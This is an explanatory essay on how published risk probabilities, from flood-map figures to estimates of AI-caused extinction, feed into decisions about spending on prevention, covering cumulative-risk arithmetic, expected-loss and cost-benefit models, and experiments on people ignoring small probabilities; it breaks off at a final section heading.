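# How stated risk probabilities shape investment in preventing rare catastrophes

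## Stated probabilities and the decisions they feed

A stated probability is an estimate, made public by a person or organization, of how likely an event is. It is distinct from the true probability, which may be unknowable, and from what the speaker privately believes. Agencies and scientists publish such estimates for floods, earthquakes, asteroid strikes and, more recently, catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI). A published estimate can lead people to spend money on making a disaster less likely, or to write rules that require others to do so.

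Suppose an American homeowner finds on a federal flood map that her address is in a zone where the chance of a flood in any given year is 1% or greater, according to *What Are Flood Maps?*, a training page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Suppose also that a member of Congress reads in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Reuters reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, so the two numbers are almost the same on a yearly basis, even though the homeowner's sounds negligible and the legislator's sounds like an emergency. The risks differ in the size of the loss, the evidence behind the number and what either person can do about it.

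### Event, time span and source

Anyone acting on a stated probability needs to know which event and period it covers, who produced it, and how. The homeowner can find all of this out. Her probability is that water will reach or pass a certain height at a certain place within one year, and it comes from a federal agency whose engineers study flood frequencies. Much of the data comes from river records. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* how analysts examine each year's highest flow at a streamgage, a site where a river's height and flow are recorded. The legislator's number also covers a stated event and period, but it comes from one researcher's personal judgment about something no gauge measures.

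A stated percentage can be unclear about what event it describes. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. A majority chose the meteorologists' meaning, that it rains the next day in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's, only in New York. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time tomorrow. The researchers attributed the confusion largely to the public never having learned which class of events the percentage refers to.

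Organizations that collect probabilities from experts try to close such gaps in advance. Under the European Food Safety Authority's rules, set out in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, a question to experts must specify the place or period and concern something that one could in principle observe. An example in the authority's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* is the chance that no founding population of a pest enters the European Union "within a specified time period". The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock follows a similar rule. As Harford (2026) summarizes it in *The problem with P(doom)*, he ties the forecast to an objective measure, then sets a deadline and waits. Harford reasonably adds that waiting is a poor way to test a forecast that everyone will die.

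P(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions of doom vary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and the collapse of civilization among the outcomes it can mean, and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the figure. People also use different time spans, so two people who both say 10% may hold very different views of the risk.

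### From a yearly chance to a cumulative one

Suppose the chance of a flood in any one year is p, the same every year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through a single year dry is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is that figure multiplied by itself n times, (1 − p)ⁿ. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one flood:

**cumulative chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

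A home with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26). FEMA prints the 30-year figure next to the yearly one. FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?*, a page for homeowners, rounds it to 1 in 4.

Adding up a 1% annual chance of flooding over 30 years gives 30%, close to the correct 26%. The gap widens over longer periods because addition counts periods with more than one flood more than once. Over a century, addition gives 100%, while the correct figure is 63%. The label "100-year flood" invites the same mistake because it suggests that such a flood comes once every 100 years. USGS's *100 year flood* explains that one would expect 10,000 such floods over a million years, and that two could occur in consecutive years.

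A cumulative chance P over n years converts to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), so 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year.

| Chance in one year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A stated risk of 10% is useless for setting a budget unless it comes with a time span. It could be roughly the risk over a century at 0.1% a year, over a decade at 1% a year, or over a single year at 10%. The yearly risk is a hundred times higher in the last case than in the first, and so is the amount a sensible person would pay this year to eliminate it.

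The time span of a risk estimate is easily lost when people repeat it. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out Hubinger's decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the decade correctly but a few lines later restated the claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030". A 10% risk over the little more than four years then left until the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, more than double the annual rate for 10% over a decade.

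The formula also assumes that the yearly risk is constant. Building upstream or a change in climate can raise a river's p from one decade to the next, and there is little reason to expect a new technology's yearly risk to stay constant. Someone who gives a 10% risk over a decade may think that most of it falls in the first three years. The 1.05% is then only an average, and a safety measure that takes five years to build would come too late to reduce most of the risk.

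### Expected loss

People usually weigh a probability against a cost by calculating the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a flood would do $80,000 of damage to the house, a 1% yearly chance of flooding gives an expected loss of $800 a year, or $24,000 over the 30-year mortgage. Multiplying the damage by the 26% cumulative chance from the formula gives $20,800, which is too low because the house can flood more than once. The cumulative chance is the right multiplier for extinction, which can happen only once.

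The same calculation can be done in lives. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that if mathematicians cut the risk of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives. That is a thousandth of everyone alive, so the 0.1% must mean a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A reader who took it as a relative cut, from 10% to 9.99%, would get about 800,000 lives. Small changes in small probabilities are easy to misstate by a factor of ten, which makes the estimated change in expected losses wrong by the same factor.

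A 1% chance of losing $80,000 and a 40% chance of losing $2,000 have the same expected loss, $800, but few householders would consider them equal, since the larger loss could ruin them. Expected loss also doesn't show what any particular measure achieves. The amount the homeowner should spend on flood protection depends on how much of the $800 a given measure removes, not on the full $800.

### Prevention, insurance and who pays

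Money spent in response to a stated probability can serve different purposes. The distinctions go back to the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, and *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, surveys the work that followed. Insurance transfers a risk to somebody else without changing the risk itself. What economists call self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, as stronger doors and locks do for burglary. Self-insurance, which involves no insurer, reduces the size of the loss when the event happens, as sprinklers do in a fire and seat belts in a crash. Many measures reduce both the probability and the size of a loss, and the survey gives good brakes as an example.

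Economists often use "prevention" to cover both self-protection and self-insurance. The narrower sense that matters most for a stated probability is self-protection, which is spending that lowers the probability itself. A homeowner who raises her ground floor is buying self-protection, because fewer floods will reach it. An insurance policy would pay her after a flood but leave the chance of her living room flooding unchanged.

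Insurance pays out exactly when the buyer needs money. Prevention costs the same whatever happens, so a person who pays for it and suffers the disaster anyway is worse off than if she had not paid. Insured people do not necessarily neglect prevention, however. Courbage and colleagues report Ehrlich and Becker's surprising result that the availability of insurance can increase spending on prevention, depending on how likely the loss is.

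Insurance is of limited use against the loss of things that money cannot replace, from family snapshots to the life of a child. In *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, Cook and Graham (1977) showed that a rational person will typically insure such things for less than they are worth to her, even at a fair price, because cash does not restore what she has lost. In one of their illustrations, a household insures each member only for that person's net financial contribution plus funeral expenses, which implies a negative demand for insurance on a dependent child, even though the child is still worth protecting. When a loss is irreplaceable, the amount of insurance people buy therefore understates what prevention is worth to them. Human extinction is the limiting case, because no insurer or policyholder would survive it.

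The homeowner can respond to her stated probability by raising her floor, but she cannot build a dike alone, and the legislator's constituents cannot individually reduce the chance of extinction. Collective protection lowers the probability for many people at once. Cook and Graham, whose examples include law enforcement and highway design, value it as the sum of the benefits to each person. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the same distinctions to whole countries. Funding such protection is an old problem in public finance. Each person gains from the dike whether or not she contributed, so voluntary payments tend to fall short of the total benefit and the decision passes to governments.

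The amount worth spending on prevention can also depend on whether insurance exists. Cook and Graham borrow an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a town without fire insurance spends $12,000 a year renting a fire engine that prevents only one fire a year, which would do $10,000 of damage. If the town has 100 households, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10,000, the expected loss per household is $100. But a family that would have to bear the whole $10,000 itself may be willing to pay $120 to avoid the risk, and 100 such payments cover the engine. Once the town organizes an insurance pool, $100 a household compensates every victim in full, and the engine is worth only $10,000. The pool works because one fire leaves the rest of the town's wealth intact. No such pool can cover a disaster that strikes all the potential insurers together, so the cheaper alternative to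 prevention is lost.

### From the number to the money

A published probability affects spending on prevention through several steps. Someone must produce the number, and others must notice it, give it enough weight, believe it, and turn it into spending or a rule. The order can vary, since people may doubt the number from the start and consider it no further. The number can fail to affect prevention at any of these steps.

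A stated probability can be flawed from the start because it is wrong or because it leaves out the event or the time span. It may also never have been meant to guide action. Harford points out that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention and to build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising the forecasts that had come true.

A sound probability estimate may then reach nobody, or reach people who ignore it. Some people treat any probability below a personal cut-off as zero, which is called threshold neglect. A homeowner who ignores a 1% annual risk might not ignore a 26% risk over her 30-year mortgage, although the two figures describe the same risk. In the opposite error, probability neglect, people react to how terrible an outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. Even when people take the number in, experiments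 on choice show that their decisions respond to a transformed probability, w(p), rather than to p itself. Someone can accurately repeat that a risk is 1% and still act as though it were 5%. Economists call this probability weighting.

Whether people believe a stated probability depends heavily on its source. The flood figure is based on river records, while Shendruk dismisses p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign". Such doubt is often fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is near zero. Someone who rejects 10% as baseless has no estimate left, and a legislator who then votes as if the risk were zero has implicitly adopted an estimate of her own. When sources give a range or contradict one another, the probability itself is uncertain, which economists call ambiguity.

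At the last link, a stated probability shapes spending or law. In the 1960s the US government made the 1% flood the basis of its National Flood Insurance Program because, according to USGS's *100-Year flood*, officials thought it a fair balance between protecting the public and overly strict regulation. River records can show how high the 1% flood reaches, but the choice of 1% was political. Today, a homeowner inside the flood zone with a government-backed mortgage must buy flood insurance. The flood figure is unusual because this requirement skips the middle links, applying whether or not she notices, weighs or believes the probability.

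A single cutoff is efficient, but it treats houses with nearly equal risks differently. A house with a 0.9% yearly chance of flooding has a 24% chance of flooding over 30 years, against 26% for a house at 1%, but its owner is not required to buy flood insurance. The rule also requires only insurance, which doesn't prevent flooding. Any prevention has to come through other uses of the 1% figure, chiefly the floodplain management programs that federal agencies and most states base on it.

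Where no such rule exists, a stated probability leads to investment only if each person whose agreement is needed sees it, takes it seriously, trusts its source and can afford to act. Spending alone does not show which of these steps failed. A family with no flood protection may never have seen the map, or it may have rounded a 1% annual risk down to zero, distrusted the agency or lacked the money. Restating the risk over 30 years could help a family that rounds down, but not one that distrusts the agency. A family that cannot afford the work needs a grant or a loan.

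## How much prevention a given probability justifies

Prevention is worth buying when it costs less than the expected loss it removes. Write p₀ for the probability of the disaster without the measure, p₁ for the probability with it, and L for the size of the loss. The measure lowers the expected loss from p₀L to p₁L, so it pays for itself if

**cost < (p₀ − p₁) × L**

Suppose the homeowner with $80,000 at stake and a 1% yearly chance of a flood could build a low wall that costs $150 a year and cuts that chance to 0.6%. The wall would remove $320 of expected loss a year, so she should build it. A higher wall would cost another $250 a year and cut the chance to 0.4%, which would remove only $160 more. She should stop at the low wall, even though the higher wall's total benefit of $480 exceeds its total cost of $400. Where spending can rise in small steps, the rule is to stop when the last dollar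 removes just a dollar of expected loss.

### The drop in probability matters, not its level

The justified spending on prevention depends on how far a measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe. A 0.1% risk may therefore justify a great deal of prevention if a cheap measure eliminates it, while a 10% risk that nobody can lower justifies none. The stated probability still matters because no measure can lower the risk by more than that amount. It matters more when a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, as a dike does if it holds back half of all floods. The drop is then that share multiplied by the stated probability, p₀, so the justified spending rises in proportion to p₀.

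The share of the risk that prevention can remove often changes when the probability goes up. For example, someone may raise her p(doom) from 10% to 50% because she has concluded that no known safety method works, in which case she should spend less on those methods than before.

Putting a price on a reduction in the risk of death requires a value for L. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

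Now imagine a programme that cuts the chance of everyone in the United States dying from 10% to 9%, and compare it with one that makes the same proportional cut from 0.38%, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that skilled forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. With a population of 330 million, the results are:

| | From 10% to 9% | From 0.38% to 0.342% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in risk | 1 percentage point | 0.038 percentage points |
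| Expected lives saved | 3.3 million | 125,400 |
| Value at $14.2 million each | $46.9 trillion | $1.78 trillion |

A $500 billion programme that removes a tenth of the risk is justified at either probability, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 26 could still agree to fund it. Their disagreement matters only if the programme costs between $1.78 trillion and $46.9 trillion. But a tenth is a large reduction. If the programme removes only a thousandth of the risk, the disagreement matters at costs between $18 billion and $469 billion, a range that includes many real government programmes.

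The $46.9 trillion figure may be too high. It comes to $142,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person, and it applies a value that agencies measure for risk changes of about 1 in 10,000 to a change a hundred times larger. People could not afford to pay at that rate for so large a change. The figure also treats the benefit as immediate. If the deaths would otherwise occur ten years from now, discounting at 3% a year reduces the value by about a quarter, and discounting at 7% reduces it by about half. The way people actually value a drop in risk differs from this arithmetic in several ways.

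### Prevention by someone who fears large losses

The expected-value rule treats a dollar as equally useful to a rich person and a ruined one. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, dropped that assumption. Suppose a person with wealth W spends e on prevention, which lowers her chance of losing L to p(e). If U measures how much good her remaining wealth does her, she wants to maximize

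**(1 − p(e)) × U(W − e) + p(e) × U(W − L − e)**

Risk aversion can raise or lower a person's spending on prevention relative to the simple rule. A risk-averse person gains more from avoiding a large loss, but the money she spends on prevention leaves her even worse off if the loss happens anyway.

With insurance, the simple rule can apply to her again. If an insurer can see what she has done to protect the house and charges a fair premium of p(e) × L, full cover leaves her with W − e − p(e)L whether or not the flood comes. She should then spend on protection until the last dollar lowers her premium by a dollar, which can be more than she would spend without insurance. If the premium doesn't depend on precautions, a fully insured owner has no financial reason to take any.

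### What governments should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the expected-value rule to the US federal budget. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. Combining estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk of such a catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. That gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

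Their proposed package includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The benefit is $646 billion even when each life is valued at $7 million, the low end of the official range at the time, and the total is discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

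This calculation depends almost entirely on the 0.1-point drop in risk, not on the 1.85%. Shulman and Thornley base that drop on a judgement that, given what we know, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of the ways the next decade might go. The package breaks even at a drop of about 0.06 points, so a reader who thinks the total risk for the decade is 0.05% must reject it on these assumptions, because even removing all of that risk wouldn't be enough. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the drop, which would make the case far stronger, but that estimate is also a judgement.

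The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost less than that. Pandemics of that size have occurred about once a century, so their probability can be estimated from past events, unlike that of an unprecedented catastrophe.

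All these sums leave out people not yet born. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and that no democratic government could sustain such a policy. They want governments to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending much more than governments do now.

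### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the observation that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. His model has a single extinction risk, which either strikes or does not after ten years of spending:

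**remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the amount spent, and α is how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

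The best policy under these assumptions is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
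| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Twenty years until the risk strikes | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one present-day population | 29.5 |

More effective spending doesn't always justify more of it. At 80%, a smaller budget already removes most of what can be removed.

Jones also gives a quick test for whether to spend anything. The test multiplies the share of a year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk by the ten years and by the one-half effectiveness. Spending is worthwhile only if the result exceeds 1. In the baseline, people would pay 60% of a year's GDP, so the result is 3. At a risk of 0.1%, the result is 0.3 and the best budget is zero. In the full equation, the threshold for spending is a risk of about 0.24%. If the risk for the coming decade were 0.38%, the same equation would give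 a budget of about 5% of GDP; at 10%, it would give about 40%. Because of the diminishing returns, a 26-fold difference in probability becomes roughly an eightfold difference in spending.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

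The weak point in Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of safety spending, because he chose the one-half figure as a baseline and did not derive it from any record of what such spending has achieved. His formula also assumes that spending cannot make matters worse. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) feared that $100 billion a year might do net harm, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions an earlier premise, that a superintelligent AI with goals unlike ours would harm people at all, and argues that economists should examine such an AI's incentives.

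*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a benevolent planner facing a risk near 1% would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it, and concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the 10% is the most that eliminating the risk entirely would be worth, and no available measure can guarantee that. The figure is little help in deciding how much to spend on measures that only reduce the risk.

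### Several catastrophes at once

If a calculation supports spending 15.8% of GDP on one risk, advocates of preventing pandemics or nuclear war could present similar calculations, and a country can't spend 15% of its income on each. A $400 billion package, about 0.14% of GDP over the decade, does not raise this problem. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that large prevention projects cannot be assessed one at a time, even when each is worth more than it costs.

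In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless averted, and each would halve consumption. If only one existed, society would give up 33% of its consumption, both now and at that date, to avert it. If both exist, society would give up 40% to avert one of them, because people who expect to be poor value what they have left more highly. It would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than twice the 40% it would give up to avert one.

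Suppose averting either of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one alone is worth 40%, so each project is justified. But once society has paid for the first, averting the second is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs. Society does best by averting only one, even though the two are identical.

Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven catastrophes, using what they call rough numbers. With moderate aversion to risk, the best policy averts five and leaves out earthquakes and climate change. With stronger aversion, it averts the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very severe, and leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. When the sums are large, how much to spend on preventing one disaster therefore depends on what else threatens the same income and what society is already paying to prevent, as well as on the disaster's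 stated probability.

### Fat tails

The disasters discussed so far have had a known size or range of sizes. The harm from climate change could be almost any size, and the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can invalidate the calculation. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), he fits two standard probability curves to the same beliefs about how much the planet warms if greenhouse gases double: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The curves diverge at higher temperatures. The chance of 10°C or more is 1.4% on the curve with a "fat" tail, where probabilities shrink slowly, and 0.00007% on the thin-tailed one. The first estimate is 20,000 times the second, and there is hardly any evidence about such extreme warming to help choose between them.

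Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), takes the argument to its extreme. An extra unit of consumption is worth more the poorer people are, and in the usual economic models its value grows without bound as consumption approaches zero. Finite data can't establish how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes become more extreme. Once the model allows for that uncertainty, the probabilities fall too slowly to offset the rising value, and the expected value of guaranteeing an extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to protect the future. Weitzman did not recommend that. He capped the loss using an equivalent of the value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole, and admitted that the answer then depends heavily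 on that value, which nobody knows.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail alone does not make the theorem hold. In his simplified version, a standard measure of risk aversion must also exceed one plus a number that is lower for fatter tails. He studied collapses in output across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, took that number to be about 3, and judged the required risk aversion of 4 to be higher than people normally show. This part of his reply is open to doubt, because his own estimate for the worst collapses was 2.36, which lowers the required risk aversion to about 3.4. Martin and Pindyck also report that economists commonly use values from 2 to 5.

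Nordhaus's better argument is that the theorem leaves out policy. Asteroids too large to deflect, for example, may account for most of the expected loss but have no bearing on how much to spend on deflection. As with the expected-value rule, the spending justified depends on how much of the loss it can prevent. Weitzman's warning still applies where policy changes the odds of the worst outcomes, as cutting emissions does. The published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

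### Whether to disregard tiny probabilities

Nordhaus also shows why some people want to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. The usual models treat losing everything as infinitely bad, so they imply that the world should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or unimaginably smaller. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then justify any budget. No one can tell a chance of one in ten billion from one in a hundred billion, so the decision would rest on a number without evidence. Counting probabilities below some cut-off as zero would prevent people from justifying budgets this way.

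The main objection to a cut-off is that the size of a probability depends on how one divides the risk. The homeowner's 1% yearly chance of a flood is about 0.003% a day. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, she could ignore the risk every day for 30 years, even though her chance of a flood over that time is 26%. She could apply the cut-off to the whole 30 years instead, but the idea of a cut-off gives no basis for choosing one period over the other. Dividing the risk by person causes the same problem. A road-safety measure that lowers each American's risk of death by one in a million seems negligible to each person, but it saves 330 lives.

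Weitzman adds that cutting off a fat tail only hides the problem, because the answer then depends on the cut-off chosen. Nordhaus suggests testing how much this matters by repeating the analysis with lower cut-offs. For example, a planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow building might first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance, then lower the threshold to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The planner can safely ignore the remaining tail if the safe distance levels off, but no cut-off is safe if the distance keeps growing.

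A limit on the size of the loss can largely replace a probability cut-off, without treating any probability as zero. If each of eight billion people counts for $14.2 million, averting a one-in-ten-billion chance of extinction is worth about $11 million, and spending $10 trillion to avert extinction is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds about 1 in 11,000. Counting trillions of possible future people as well removes this limit, which is why the longtermist argument justifies too much spending.

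Neither 0.38% nor 10% is tiny in this sense. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that the UN's climate panel uses "extremely unlikely" for chances of up to 5%, and that most of the risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, fall in that range. But the reduction in risk from a single project can be tiny. At the official value of a life, a $10 million research project pays for itself if it lowers the risk of Americans' extinction by about two in a billion, and nobody could check whether it had. It makes more sense to judge such projects together, as Shulman and Thornley do, because people can at least use evidence to argue about whether a whole programme lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

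## Why very low probabilities are treated as zero

Many people behave as if they had a cut-off below which they ignore a risk, although such a cut-off is hard to justify. In the threshold model, associated mainly with the economist Howard Kunreuther, each person has a cut-off probability, p*, often without knowing it. They weigh the cost of protection against the possible loss only if the risk seems more likely than p*.

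When a probability falls below someone's cut-off, the price of protection and the size of the loss hardly matter. Suppose that the homeowner with a 1% yearly chance of a flood ignores anything under 2%. She would not build the $150 wall even if it cost $15 or a flood would do ten times the damage. Someone who only found the wall too expensive would respond to a discount. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted in the 1970s that even 90% subsidies had failed to stimulate sales of flood insurance, as one would expect if many people dismissed the risk before considering the price.

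A cut-off can also make people spend too much. Suppose the homeowner's cut-off is 0.5%. The low wall leaves her with a 0.6% chance of a flood, which she still counts. The higher wall, which costs a total of $400 a year, leaves her with a 0.4% chance, which she treats as zero. She therefore thinks the higher wall removes her whole $800 expected loss, when it removes only $480, and she builds it even though the low wall is better value.

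People seem to value protection more when it feels as if it eliminates a risk. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked students about a vaccine that would lower their chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. When the vaccine protected half of those who took it, 40% said they would get vaccinated. When it gave complete protection against one of two equally common strains and none against the other, 57% did. These probabilities are not tiny, so the result supports the idea of a cut-off only indirectly.

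### Urns, farms and conflicting results

The best-known evidence for a cut-off comes from *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977). Participants imagined drawing one ball from each of several urns. If they drew a blue ball, they lost points unless they had bought insurance for one point. One urn held a single blue ball among 1,000, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Another held 250 blue balls among 1,000, with a penalty of 4 points. The expected loss was one point for every urn, so the insurance was always fairly priced, and anyone who feared large losses should have insured against the single blue ball first. Instead, people strongly preferred to insure against the likely, small losses.

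Because the urn game involved no real money, the researchers also built a computer game, which Kunreuther and Slovic describe in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (1977). Players ran a farm for five hours, choosing crops, fertilizers and insurance for each year, and their earnings in the game determined their pay. Insurance against any hazard cost $500, just above the expected loss of $495. Only 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980.

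One explanation is that people treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. Another is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a huge loss feels less bad than its size suggests. This can't fully explain the behavior, because people who felt this way would refuse fairly priced insurance at every probability. Kunreuther and Slovic add a third possibility that doesn't require a cut-off. People may think of insurance as an investment, and a policy against a likely loss is more likely to pay them something back.

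Later experiments often failed to reproduce the pattern. Theil reviewed several of them in *To Insure or not to Insure?* (2000) and ran his own with 118 students in Vienna. He used money instead of points, and gave the average number of losses per thousand instead of using urns. His students insured most readily against the rarest losses, the opposite of what the farm players did.

| Chance of the loss | Insured in the farm game | Insured in Theil's experiment |
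|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | not offered | 59.8% |
| 0.2% | 33% | not offered |
| 0.5% | not offered | 59.0% |
| 1% | 45% | 57.3% |
| 5% | 52% | 41.9% |
| 10% | 49% | 36.8% |
| 25% | 73% | 28.2% |

Theil concluded that the original result was an artefact of the urns and points. However, he pooled four groups, 491 people in all. Only the 1977 group had played for points and only his own had seen losses per thousand, so any other difference between the groups could equally explain the results. His explanation also doesn't cover the farm game, which used dollars and natural hazards. A later experiment did replicate his students' behaviour. People earned up to $60 in a quiz and then chose whether to insure it, and they bought more cover against rarer losses when the expected loss was the same.

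So people do not generally prefer to insure against likely losses rather than unlikely ones. These experiments test less well whether people overlook unlikely losses, because asking a student a yes-or-no question about a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000 draws attention to that risk. The farm players also had to think about crops and fertilizers, which is closer to how a householder encounters flood risk. Those other decisions may be why so many of them left the rarest hazard uninsured.

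### People who pay nothing and people who pay too much

When experimenters ask people how much they would pay to insure against an unlikely loss, the answers tend to fall into two groups. In McClelland, Schulze and Coursey's 1993 paper, subtitled "A bimodal response to unlikely events", some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. *High Stakes Decision Making* attributes the zero bids to people who thought the loss was too unlikely to be worth any protection.

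People remain split when the stakes are high. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing for protection and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. People may find an exact small probability easier to dismiss than a vague one.

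Averages can hide the split between people who ignore a small risk and people who overpay to avoid it. Imagine ten people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $60,000, an expected loss of $6. Six would pay nothing for insurance and four would pay $40. The average is $16, which suggests that people overreact to small risks, yet if insurance is sold at $6, six of the ten remain unprotected. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) point out that standard models account for how people overweight low probabilities but not for how they tend to ignore extremely low ones. Those models therefore predict that everyone will insure fully against a sufficiently unlikely loss, even at a price above the expected loss.

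Researchers tried to measure the cut-off below which people treat a probability as zero in an online experiment with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. The homeowners imagined owning a €240,000 house and having €60,000 in the bank, and were told a flood would cost them €60,000. They then said how much they would pay for insurance as the yearly chance of a flood rose in steps from 1 in 10,000. About three quarters would pay something even at 1 in 10,000, where the expected loss is €6. Most of the others started paying at a higher probability, and 59 never did.

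Cut-offs tended to be lower among people who worried about flooding or expected to regret being uninsured if a flood came. Income and education made no difference to the cut-off, although richer and better-educated people offered more when they did pay. The decision to pay therefore seems to have different causes from the amount offered. However, the relationships were weak, and nearly half the participants at least once offered more for protection against a smaller risk than against a larger one. Robinson and Botzen (2019) further examined the role of worry and anticipated regret, and compared real with hypothetical payments. They call the dismissal of flood risk "probability neglect", a term that other researchers use for the opposite mistake.

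If worry and regret do lower the cut-off, a vivid account of a flood could persuade some people whom a lower price would not. But Slovic and colleagues argued in a paper on seat belts that lurid descriptions of accidents fail unless they also make an accident seem more likely. They cited a review of frightening health messages that suggested threats can even backfire. People may easily believe that not brushing their teeth will give them cavities but doubt that it will leave them blind.

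### Making a tiny number mean something

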